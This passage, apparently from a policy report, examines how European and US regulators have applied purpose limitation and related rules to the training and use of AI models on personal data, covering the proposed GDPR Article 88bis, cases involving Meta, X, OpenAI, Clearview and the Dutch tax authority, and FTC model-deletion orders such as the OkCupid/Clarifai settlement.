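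These standards are realistic. If regulators required a list of every future use, a developer would have to either stop building general-purpose models or write a list too long to be informative. But a capability is a poor substitute for a purpose, because "estimating depression from speech" describes a doctor's use and an employer's use equally well, and so doesn't limit who may run the model or why. The CNIL asks for a more precise purpose when the developer knows the use in advance, so the models with the widest range of uses have the least precise descriptions.

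Australia has a more direct test for developers that want to train a model on personal information they already hold. According to *Top five takeaways*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, a developer without consent must show that the person would reasonably expect the secondary use and that it is related to the primary purpose, unless another exception applies. For sensitive information, the use must be directly related. Expectations at the time of collection matter most, which makes it harder for a company to argue that people have since become used to AI training. If the developer can't clearly meet this standard, the regulator advises it to seek consent or offer a meaningful opt-out. The screening tool could well meet the standard, but the insurer's tool almost certainly would not. The test depends on what the patient expected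 and why her information was collected, so it too doesn't cover the stranger who later applies for insurance.

### The proposed Article 88bis

The GDPR may soon address AI training explicitly. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c as part of the Digital Omnibus. It would recognise that an organisation may have a "legitimate interest" in developing and operating AI, which is a legal basis that does not require consent. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their own version, now called Article 88bis, as a negotiating position. The existing GDPR still applies.

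Article 6(1)(f) already provides legitimate interest as a legal basis. An organisation must identify a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Opinion 28/2024 accepts that AI developers and deployers can sometimes meet these conditions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that AI companies often rely on this basis today but that its use has been legally contested. Article 88bis would write its use for AI systems and models into the law.

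The governments changed course more than once before reaching this position. In March, Latvia objected that special rules for AI would undermine a law meant to apply equally to every technology (Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). The April draft dropped the article, although Agence Europe (2026) reported that the EU's data protection authorities had supported it on the condition that the law added safeguards. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that a May draft brought back wording on legitimate interest. In June, Cyprus, which then chaired the negotiations, wanted to keep the wording in a recital. Ireland took over the chair in July, and the October text restored a full article.

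The safeguards also changed. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission's version required a balancing test and named data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object. The governments' text, as Cornelißen describes it, requires protective measures and applies the right to object in Article 21 to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Under Article 21, people usually have to give reasons related to their own situation, and an organisation can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue. The Commission's proposal would therefore have given a stronger right to somebody who simply did not want a company to train on her old messages.

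Sensitive data would have a separate and narrower exception. Cornelißen explains that it would cover health data and similar information only if they appeared in training data incidentally, and that developers would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This exception would not help a hospital that deliberately collects recordings of depressed patients, since the health data would not be incidental.

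A related change, a proposed article on pseudonymisation, could matter more to the hospital. Coded data would not count as personal data for a recipient who could not identify the people behind it. The GDPR, including purpose limitation, might then not apply to an independent developer that received coded recordings, as long as it could not identify the speakers. The hospital would still need a lawful purpose for sharing the recordings, and would probably have to disguise the voices as well as remove the names.

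Supporters mainly want legal certainty. *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* argued that a recital would let each country interpret the rule differently, and that small companies faced long and expensive assessments before they could train a model. The October text gave supporters the article they wanted. But Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) warned that the authorities that had interpreted the GDPR broadly would interpret new exemptions narrowly unless the EU also reformed enforcement.

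The harshest criticism came two days after the agreement, in noyb's *AI* (2026). Max Schrems, who founded the Austrian privacy group, called the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb argues that companies could use almost any personal data they had collected over past decades, even about people who were never their customers, because the law would automatically assume that the companies' interest in AI came first. It also argues that the safeguards add nothing, since the right to object and the duty to take protective measures would apply anyway.

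Cornelißen disagrees about the automatic assumption. He writes that an organisation would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f). Rudl (2026) likewise reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Article 6 would remain the legal basis. This is the more natural reading, so noyb overstates the text's legal effect. But noyb's concern about the practical effect is reasonable, because a regulator might hesitate to find that a user's rights outweigh an interest that legislators had singled out for approval. Even the Cypriot chair warned in June that special wording for AI could end up "potentially prejudging" the balancing test.

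noyb's claim about old data also passes over purpose limitation. A company with a legal basis for AI training must still pass the compatibility test if it collected the data for something else. If a social network collected private messages so that friends could talk, Article 88bis would not by itself make AI training compatible with that purpose. The company would, however, find it easier to argue that a use named in the GDPR was one its users should have expected.

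Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises an October paper on AI training by Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law. Korff concludes that the GDPR, as courts and regulators interpret it, already sets strict limits on automated decisions by AI. He welcomes the withdrawal of a plan to narrow the definition of personal data, but warns that attempts to revive it continue and that the narrower definition would fundamentally undermine data protection. He also opposes proposals that would weaken people's rights to information, to object and to avoid automated decisions. For someone applying for insurance or a job, those rights matter more than the legal basis for training because they apply when the insurer or employer makes a decision about them.

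Article 88bis would also affect deployment directly, since it covers the operation of AI as well as its development. The Brussels think tank CERRE's report *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) criticised the Commission's proposal for leaving "operation" undefined. In ordinary language, an insurer that runs a voice model on its callers is operating an AI system. If the model estimates depression, the insurer would still need an exception for health data, and the exception for incidental data would not fit. An insurer might instead estimate how likely a caller is to accept a higher price. That estimate is not obviously health data, so the insurer could cite Article 88bis and argue that its interest outweighs the caller's.

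National governments are divided over the package. noyb reported that Germany supported the article, while Rudl reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' overall position. Both may be right, because Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. In September, noyb's *KI* (2026) said that Germany wanted to go further on AI by restricting people's rights to information and correction.

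The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Rudl expects a common position in February 2027. The Parliament, the governments and the Commission cannot begin negotiating the final text until the Parliament has agreed on its position.

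## What has purpose-limitation enforcement achieved in Europe?

European regulators have been able to enforce the GDPR's purpose limitation rule since May 2018, but they have rarely relied on it alone to stop an organisation from training or using an AI system. They have halted or delayed several training plans, mostly on other grounds. They have usually acted late against harmful uses, and some of the companies they fined have not paid.

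### Counting the decisions

Nobody has published a sound count of the decisions based on purpose limitation. The best-known database of GDPR fines, which belongs to the law firm CMS, held 2,685 fines worth about €6.11 billion on 1 March 2026, according to CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026). CMS assigns each fine to one of nine types of violation, such as weak security or a missing legal basis, but has no separate type for purpose limitation. A fine for breaking that rule would usually fall under "non-compliance with general data processing principles", the second most common type, which also covers failures to keep records or assess risks.

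*Investigating GDPR Fines in the Light of Data Flows* (Saemann, Theis and colleagues, 2022) sorted 856 of the fines into 29 narrower categories, but again none was for purpose limitation. It classed some cases of secondary use as processing without a legal basis, because an organisation had begun lawfully and then extended the processing beyond what its legal basis allowed. That category contains 409 fines, and the study does not separate the cases of secondary use from the rest.

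Researchers can count decisions about some other rules more easily. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) found 4,206 enforcement decisions from the GDPR's first five years and picked out the 205 that cited the right to erasure. That right has its own article, whereas purpose limitation is one line of Article 5, which CMS's *Executive summary* calls a "catch-all provision". A search for that line would find some cases but overstate the fines for breaching it. If an authority fined a company €20 million for ten breaches, only one of them of purpose limitation, the results would include the whole €20 million.

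Any count of fines also leaves out companies that dropped a plan after talking to a regulator. Saemann and colleagues point out that the database includes only violations that an authority fined and made public.

### Rulings on purpose limitation itself

The clearest cases are small and don't involve AI. In May 2019, Belgium's data protection authority fined a mayor €2,000 for sending election messages to people who had emailed him about a planning project. According to Global Compliance News' *First GDPR fine imposed* (2019), the authority called the infringement serious but kept the fine low because it affected few people. The case was easy to decide because the original purpose was narrow and campaigning was unrelated to it.

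An Irish case from 2022 was closer to the hospital example because it involved a decision about someone's job. A hospice had installed cameras for security. While investigating graffiti, it found footage of an employee taking unauthorised breaks and used what it had learned to discipline him. The Irish regulator sided with the hospice, but years after the disciplinary action the Court of Appeal ruled for the employee, holding that discipline was a different and incompatible purpose. The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects' data and GDPR* notes that the judges turned to guidance from 2013 because the parties agreed that neither the EU's Court of Justice nor any national court had ruled on the issue.

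The Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's version of the rule in October 2022, in a case about Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. In 2018 Digi had copied customers' data into a second database to run tests after a technical fault. It forgot to delete the copy, which an ethical hacker found about a year and a half later. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, and Digi challenged the decision in court.

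Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* explains that the judges held that a company may copy data into a test database if the tests are compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. They saw a specific link between the two because Digi's customers had paid for a service and Digi needed to correct errors that could disrupt it. However, under a separate rule on storage, Digi could not keep the copy once it had finished the tests.

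The ruling gives some support to a company that trains a model to fix faults in the service its customers already use. A company that trains a general-purpose model on the same records would find it harder to show such a specific link. The Court did not consider AI training, so national authorities still have to decide how far the ruling applies to it.

### Before training

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced its most direct success in stopping a training plan before it began. Several companies offer AI agents that can read a user's email and direct messages to carry out tasks, and some had planned to train models on the messages their agents accessed. The regulator announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that the companies had made clear commitments not to do so.

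The regulator was especially concerned about people who write to someone with an agent, since they probably don't know the agent exists. They are data subjects who never dealt with the company. The regulator did not mention purpose limitation, although the rule seems to fit their situation well, because a person who emails a friend about an illness does so to tell the friend. It called training on private communications a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, but it did not cite an article, and it did not fine or name any company.

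The commitments cover only training, so an agent can still read a friend's message to answer it or to book an appointment. They also depend on the regulator noticing when a company breaks them. The regulator has promised to make sure the companies keep them and to take further action where necessary. Several companies have made similar commitments about health data and other sensitive information, but talks on these continue.

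The statement came ten weeks after the regulator described its general approach in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads most EU cases about them. Under its supervision programme, companies voluntarily present a product before launch, outside any formal inquiry. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok between 2021 and 2025.

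The regulator spends a growing share of its time on this work. By May 2026, AI accounted for a quarter of its engagement with companies, and generative AI products made up 79% of that AI engagement (Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). Across all subjects, the regulator held 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, 498 of them with multinational technology companies, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

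Most of the engagements on AI ended in recommendations. The regulator credits them with significant improvements in four areas: legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. Purpose limitation is not among them, and the report's chapter on AI technologies has no separate section on it. Transparency was the most frequent problem and came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Some companies had a reason for saying little, for example that fraudsters could evade a detection system if they knew how it worked. The regulator replied that telling people afterwards could not make up for failing to tell them beforehand.

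These figures show that the regulator sees many products early. They are weaker evidence that it changes what companies do, because the regulator reports its own results and recommendations do not bind companies the way orders do.

### During and after training

In 2024, Google, Meta, X and LinkedIn delayed or suspended generative AI plans in the EU while regulators asked about their training data, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024). X had already started training Grok on Europeans' public posts when, in August 2024, the Irish regulator asked the High Court to stop it. This was the first time the regulator had used its emergency power under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act (Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025)). X agreed to suspend its use of certain data. DLA Piper (2025) reported that the regulator welcomed this.

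The court action was quick and had a real effect, but the agreement covered only posts that X had collected between early May and the start of August 2024. It did not settle whether X could train on other posts. In April 2025, the regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train generative models.

In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts at the Irish regulator's request. It announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead. The Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training.

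The court refused on 23 May 2025, and Meta began training four days later. After a summary assessment, the court concluded that Meta could rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis. The judges accepted that Meta could not achieve its aim equally well by less intrusive means. They also gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta would remove some identifying details, and that users could object or make their posts private.

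The case depended on the balance between Meta's interests and those of its users, so purpose limitation played little part, even though many of the posts were years old and the people who wrote them could hardly have had AI training in mind. The year's delay led Meta to give users clearer notices and an easier way to object. But people who had stopped using Facebook might not have seen the notices, and people mentioned in a friend's public post had less control over it than the friend did.

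Italy's data protection authority acted when ChatGPT was already in wide use. OpenAI had launched it in November 2022, and in March 2023 the authority temporarily barred the company from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with better notices and a way to object to training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the order applied to the service in Italy, while some of the authority's concerns were about earlier training that had already shaped the model.

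In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis and for not telling people enough about it. The authority also objected to weak age checks and an unreported data breach, and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI changed how it treated users in Italy, but it did not have to withdraw the model.

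### When someone uses the system

The American company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from websites and social media and used them to build a facial search engine, which it sells mainly to police forces. A user uploads a picture of a stranger and receives other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. The people in the photographs had posted them for friends, employers or the public, not to let the police identify them.

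Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying with its order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million. The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop collecting or using the data and, in several cases, to delete it. Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. No public record shows that it has paid any of the fines, and it has continued to sell its service.

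Clearview's database is a clear example of secondary use, but purpose limitation played only a small part in the decisions against the company. The Italian authority found that Clearview had breached purpose limitation, among several other rules. The other three authorities relied mainly on the lack of a legal basis and on Clearview's failure to respect people's rights, such as access to their own data. One possible reason is that purpose limitation works best against an organisation that changes its own purpose. Clearview collected the photographs for facial recognition from the start, so an authority could more easily argue that it had no right to collect them at all.

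In February 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined a deployer, the national police, 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview without meeting the requirements of the law on police data. It also ordered the police to train their staff and, where possible, to notify the people whose pictures officers had uploaded. Officers had already stopped using the service by then. But the authority could inspect the police and collect a fine from them, while the authorities that pursued Clearview itself had no local office to inspect or assets to seize.

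The Dutch tax authority was a domestic deployer too, but regulators did not intervene in time. Its benefits office used software to select some applications for childcare support for closer checks. Lacking Dutch citizenship was one of the factors that raised an applicant's risk score. The office also kept unnecessary records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities and searched by nationality when it suspected organised fraud. In the wider scandal, officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and ordered them to repay large sums.

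In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used nationality data. The regulator relied on the rules that processing must be lawful and fair, and found the use of nationality discriminatory. One could also describe that use as a breach of purpose limitation, since officials may need nationality to check whether someone is entitled to a benefit but not to judge whether that person is honest. The finding of discrimination addressed the harm more directly. By the time of the fine, the office had already stopped using nationality to score applications, in 2018, and had removed the second nationalities, by the summer of 2020, so the fine came too late to protect the families.

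In April 2022, the Dutch authority imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, over a fraud blacklist called the Fraud Signalling Facility. The tax authority had used the list from 2013 until shutting it down in February 2020. It included more than 270,000 people. Tax officials had added some of them on weak or outdated evidence, and people on the list could have trouble getting a payment plan or help with their debts.

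This time, the authority put a price on the failure to define a purpose. It divided the fine between six breaches.

| Breach | Share of the fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis for the list | €1,000,000 |
| No specific purpose, described in advance | €750,000 |
| Wrong or outdated information | €750,000 |
| Weak security | €500,000 |
| Late consultation of the data protection officer | €450,000 |
| Data kept too long | €250,000 |

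The missing purpose accounted for about a fifth of the total. It probably made other breaches worse, because officials who have not defined what a list is for can't easily judge who belongs on it or when to remove them. The blacklist was a database, not an AI model, but a model's score with no defined purpose would create the same difficulty.

The Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science, which runs student grants, asked for advice before building software to check whether applicants for a disability supplement had sent enough documents. It planned to train the software on about 3,000 old applications, which included names, income and health information. Staff would look at any application the software flagged as incomplete, and the software would not decide who received the money.

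In its reply on 12 June 2024, Denmark's data protection authority treated building and running the student grants agency's AI tool as separate questions (Rijo, 2026, *Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI*). The existing law on student grants allowed the agency to train the tool, but using it on new applications would require "a relatively clear supplementary national legal basis". The agency also had to contact each past applicant by letter or digital mail, because a notice on its website would not reach them properly.

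The Danish parliament passed a law permitting the tool's use in June 2025, but in November 2026 Rijo still treated it as an open question whether the agency was running it. The opinion relied on the need for a legal basis and on the duty to inform people. By requiring lawmakers to consider the use of the software separately from its training, it gave future applicants protection of their own, which purpose limitation often fails to do. This worked partly because a public agency needs a basis in law for what it does, whereas an insurer could rely on a contract or on consent, which it can arrange without parliament.

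### Why regulators were early or late

Regulators acted in time mainly when they heard about a plan before it started. The Danish agency asked for an opinion, and the companies in Ireland had to launch their products in a market where one regulator had wide powers over them. Clearview did not consult a regulator, and the Dutch tax authority ran its blacklist internally for more than six years.

Saemann and colleagues' study supports this explanation. They could identify what prompted the investigations behind 247 of the fines. In 111 cases somebody had published personal data, and in 106 a person or another company had complained. Secondary use inside an organisation often leads to neither publication nor a complaint. An applicant who doesn't know that an insurer has scored his voice can't complain about it, which is one reason the frequent transparency problems in the Irish figures matter.

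A lack of money and staff is the most common excuse for slow enforcement, and some evidence supports it. Ireland's regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025, a rise of 45%, and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reviews interviews with case officers at Britain's regulator, which suggest that limited resources affected the regulator's priorities and its preference for cooperation over confrontation.

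Critics think regulators lack the will to act. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) argued that funding was not the main problem, since Europe's authorities had a combined budget of about a third of a billion euros and Ireland's was among the five largest. noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* compares Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with its 3.7 million speeding tickets. The comparison is unfair because a camera can measure a car's speed, but a regulator has to investigate what a company did with data and why. Many complaints also turn out to be unfounded or end with the company fixing the problem. But the critics are right that money alone doesn't explain the record. The Danish authority prevented a possible problem with one written opinion, while the Dutch authority put far more effort into documenting harm that had already happened.

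Cross-border procedure better explains delays in cases about large technology companies. The authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads the investigation, then shares a draft decision with the other authorities, which can object and force a vote. At the end of 2024, 53 of the Irish regulator's 89 open inquiries were cross-border cases, according to IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report*. *5 years GDPR crisis* argued that other authorities routinely had to outvote the Irish regulator to obtain tougher action. An EU regulation adopted in late 2025 will set deadlines for these investigations from April 2027.

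But the same arrangement helped in December 2026, because one regulator could obtain commitments that cover users across the EU. Cross-border procedure can't explain the delays in the Dutch cases, where a Dutch authority was investigating a Dutch public body. Those delays had more to do with how long the practices stayed hidden.

Regulators often rely on other rules because companies state their purposes vaguely. IAPP's *Will Maryland end the era of notice and choice* describes purpose limitation as "too amorphous" to have changed much in practice and calls compatibility "a truck-sized hole" in it. To prove a breach, a regulator has to establish what the original purpose was, how far the new one departs from it and what people expected. If a company described its purpose as improving its services, almost any new use could seem related. It is often simpler to prove that a company had no legal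 basis or told people nothing. LinkedIn's €310 million fine in 2024 for analysing users' behaviour to target advertising was based on legal basis, fairness and transparency failings, although a user might well have described the problem as secondary use.

The rule can still be useful. A regulator may find it easier to persuade a company to abandon a plan if several rules count against the plan, even if the regulator relies on only one of them in its final decision. The Belgian and Irish cases show that purpose limitation can decide a dispute when the original purpose was specific. The Dutch blacklist case suggests that regulators can penalise a vague purpose without first proving that a later use was incompatible with it.

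Fines are slow to collect even when a regulator has a strong case. The Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay, and companies challenge the large ones. Challenges can succeed, as in March 2026, when a Luxembourg court set aside a €746 million fine on Amazon and sent the case back to that country's regulator (CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026 Executive Summary* (2026)). Appeals are a proper check on regulators, but a company can keep earning money from a model while it disputes a fine over how the model was trained.

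An order or commitment that takes effect before launch avoids much of this delay, so the Irish and Danish approach is more promising than larger fines. But the approach depends on someone bringing the plan to the regulator. If the hospital in the earlier example trained its model lawfully and published it in anonymous form, it would have no further plan to submit, and the insurer that later ran the model on callers might not volunteer its own.

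## What has enforcement against repurposed data achieved in the United States?

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's purpose limitation rule. Congress has restricted the reuse of particular kinds of information, such as medical, tax and children's data, and California and other states have passed broader privacy laws. For other kinds of data, the main national protection is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It does not require a company to choose a purpose when it collects data, or to keep to that purpose later.

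The FTC usually finds deception easier to prove than unfairness, because it can compare what a company told people with what the company did. When the agency announced its settlement with the dating service OkCupid, Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said it "enforces the privacy promises that companies make". To prove unfairness, which it alleged against Rite Aid, the agency must show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. This is difficult when a company has trained a model on someone's photograph, because the person may never notice any effect.

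Protection therefore depends heavily on the wording of a privacy policy. Suppose two dating services give their users' photos to the same facial recognition company. One had promised not to share them, while the other had clearly told users that it might share them with AI developers. Both groups of users lose control of their photos, but the FTC has a straightforward case only against the service that broke its promise.

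### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai's models

In 2014, OkCupid told users that it would share their personal information only with service providers, business partners and sister companies, or when the law required it. In any other case, it promised to tell them first and let them opt out. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* and Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) describe most of what happened next.

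- **September 2014.** Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, emailed an OkCupid founder to ask for data. He wrote that the service "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and OkCupid gave it access to nearly three million photos, along with users' demographic details and locations. The companies signed no contract, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the data.
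- **2019.** The New York Times reported that Clarifai had used the photos. OkCupid told users who asked about it that any suggestion that it had released their information was false. The FTC opened an inquiry.
- **May 2022.** The FTC asked a court to make OkCupid's parent company, Match, hand over documents, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. The agency won.
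- **30 March 2026.** The FTC filed its complaint together with a settlement, which included no fine.
- **7 April 2026.** Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data.
- **16 April 2026.** Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. It added that it had not shared the data with third parties.

The settlement itself required no deletion. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its sister company Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how or why they collect, use, share or delete personal information. They must report on their compliance after a year, and the order lasts for 20 years. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order would let OkCupid give photos to an AI company, as long as it told users the truth about doing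 so.

Trahan called Clarifai's deletion "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesman called the issue "completely baseless". The lack of a fine is justified because, as Reuters explains, the agency has no authority to issue penalties for the violations alleged in this case. Its failure to require deletion is harder to justify, since it had obtained deletion in earlier settlements. It could at least have sought an order requiring OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete the photos and models.

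The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that this was the first privacy case under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became FTC chair. Unlike many earlier settlements, this one did not require the companies to set up a compliance programme.

The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai had asked for the photos, but only OkCupid had made a promise about them. Under the GDPR, Clarifai would have needed its own legal basis to use them, whatever OkCupid had told its users.

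### Deletion after eleven years

About eleven years and seven months passed between Zeiler's email and the deletion. Deleting the photos still protects OkCupid's users, because nobody can steal the pictures from Clarifai or train another model on its copy anymore. Deleting the models prevents Clarifai from selling them in future.

But deletion cannot reverse what customers did with the models before then. Clarifai offers software that identifies people in images and can estimate their age, race and gender, and it has had contracts with the US military. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell which customers used the models or whose faces they analysed, and many of those people may never have had an OkCupid account.

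Clarifai may also have given up very little. Facial recognition improved enormously after 2014, so a model from that time was probably worth much less by 2026. Some of its value could also have survived the deletion. Engineers might have used an old model to label images for a newer one, for example, or a customer might have kept a copy. The Next Web notes that it is unknown whether the models survive elsewhere, either under license or in derived models.

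Even complete deletion would have given limited protection to the people whose faces Clarifai's customers analyse. A replacement model trained on photos from consenting volunteers could identify the same people just as well. Deletion remedies the misuse of OkCupid users' pictures, but it protects the people being analysed only until someone has a substitute model.

### Orders to delete models

In several earlier cases, the FTC required companies to destroy models built from wrongly obtained data. Lawyers often call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for making wrongdoers give up their profits. Before those cases, settlements had generally let companies keep the algorithms they had built with such data as long as they deleted the data itself.

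The FTC first ordered model deletion in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The company had to delete the data and everything derived from it "in whole or in part", including algorithms and equations, according to the legal review journal Jotwell. Because of the words "in part", a whole model could have to be deleted even if only a small amount of the data was used to build it.

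The next case was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. In *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*, the World Privacy Forum welcomed the requirement that the company delete its models as well as the photos. The table compares these cases with two later ones about children's data.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | When the final order came |
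|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | An app told Facebook users that it would not collect identifiable information, then collected it | The data and any algorithms derived from it | November 2019, 18 months after the company announced its closure |
| Everalbum | The company misled users about whether they controlled face recognition, and used their photos to develop its own technology | Face data taken without consent, and models developed with users' face data | May 2021, just over four years after the feature launched |
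| WW/Kurbo | A weight-management service collected children's data without proper notice to parents or their verified consent | Data without parental consent, and models developed with children's data | March 2022, about two weeks after the complaint |
| Edmodo | An education platform collected and used children's data without directly notifying parents or getting their verified consent | Improperly collected data, and models developed with it | June 2023, about five weeks after the complaint |

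The short times for Kurbo and Edmodo are counted from each complaint, which came after the company had negotiated with the FTC, so they do not measure how long the companies had used the data. The FTC also had a firmer rule to enforce in these two cases, because the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent for collecting young children's data online, whatever a company promises in its privacy policy.

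Courts have had little opportunity to test model deletion. Cambridge Analytica had already shut down and did not contest its order, and the other three companies in the table settled. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use Section 13(b), one of its main powers, to recover wrongdoers' past profits. Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that model deletion should survive this ruling because it changes what a company may do in future rather than taking its past profits. His argument, which Jotwell summarises, is plausible, but a company with a valuable model would have a strong incentive to challenge it.

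### Who bears the cost of deletion?

Christina Lee, a legal scholar, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that regulators have used one name for two different remedies. According to Margot Kaminski's 2025 review in Jotwell, the first remedy Lee identifies is destroying a model because of how its developer obtained the data, which is meant to stop a wrongdoer from profiting. The second is destroying a model because its use harms people. This resembles a product recall, which can be justified even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong.

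Deletion makes most sense when a company broke the law to build the model. For example, if a clinic had secretly recorded patients to develop a depression detector, deleting the detector would take away what the clinic gained. Deletion makes less sense if the clinic recorded them lawfully and an employer later used the detector to reject job applicants. Doctors would lose a useful tool, and the employer could switch to another detector. An order forbidding the employer to screen applicants for depression would address the harm whichever detector the employer used.

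Lee's other main objection is that the company that broke the law may not own the resulting AI model, while businesses that did nothing wrong may depend on it. Suppose the developer of a general-purpose model bought some of its training text from a supplier that had collected it illegally. Deleting the model could disable thousands of unrelated products, from translation services to hospital scheduling software, and might cost the supplier nothing.

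The OkCupid case illustrates part of this problem, because OkCupid broke its promise but it was Clarifai that deleted its models. Clarifai also bore some responsibility, since it had requested people's dating photos and accepted them without written terms. The threat of losing a model could encourage companies in its position to ask where data comes from and what the people in it were told.

Lee also observes that regulators can choose among product recalls ranging from a warning label or a small repair to an end to production. A similar range of remedies for AI might include retraining a model, blocking certain outputs or prohibiting one use. Wilf-Townsend would consider how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the company was, and whether a milder remedy, such as unlearning, would work. Kaminski objects that estimating the data's contribution to the model's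 value could undo one of the main benefits of deletion, that a regulator does not have to put a price on a privacy violation.

### Deletion as a deterrent

That benefit is central to the case for deletion as a deterrent. People whose photographs end up in a training set often can't prove a financial loss, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice under Section 5. If the worst likely outcome is an order to delete the data, a company can take the data, train its model and keep the model. The risk of losing the model makes this much less attractive, especially if the model is the company's main product. Kaminski suggests that FTC commissioners may have been building a replacement for the monetary remedies the agency lost in 2021.

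Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reports that law firms warned their clients about model deletion after FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter promoted it in February 2021, and that one firm advised AI developers to consider telling people properly how they process data. These warnings are evidence that the threat reached the people who advise companies, but weaker evidence that companies collected less data or abandoned any models as a result.

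To deter companies, a deletion order also has to come quickly and be reasonably likely. In the years before an order, a company may recover the cost of its model several times over and may have a better one. The threat of deletion has also become less credible. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that, on the day of the OkCupid settlement, commissioner Mark Meador said deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although all options remained available. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy had not required deletion either.

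Meador thought a remedy needs to solve the actual problem. That standard is reasonable, and Lee's work supports something similar, but it is a poor argument for leaving deletion out of the OkCupid settlement. A company had trained models on data it should never have received, which is the kind of problem that deletion fits best.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The federal government accepts tighter limits on its own reuse of data. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's records, even to another agency, without their written consent. One exception is for a "routine use", a disclosure for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish the routine use in advance and let the public comment.

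This resembles the GDPR's compatibility test, but the agency drafts its own list of routine uses and can add to it. A person who thinks a new use is incompatible may have to sue. A separate exception allows some disclosures for law enforcement. The Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it gives no rights to many of the people immigration authorities want to find.

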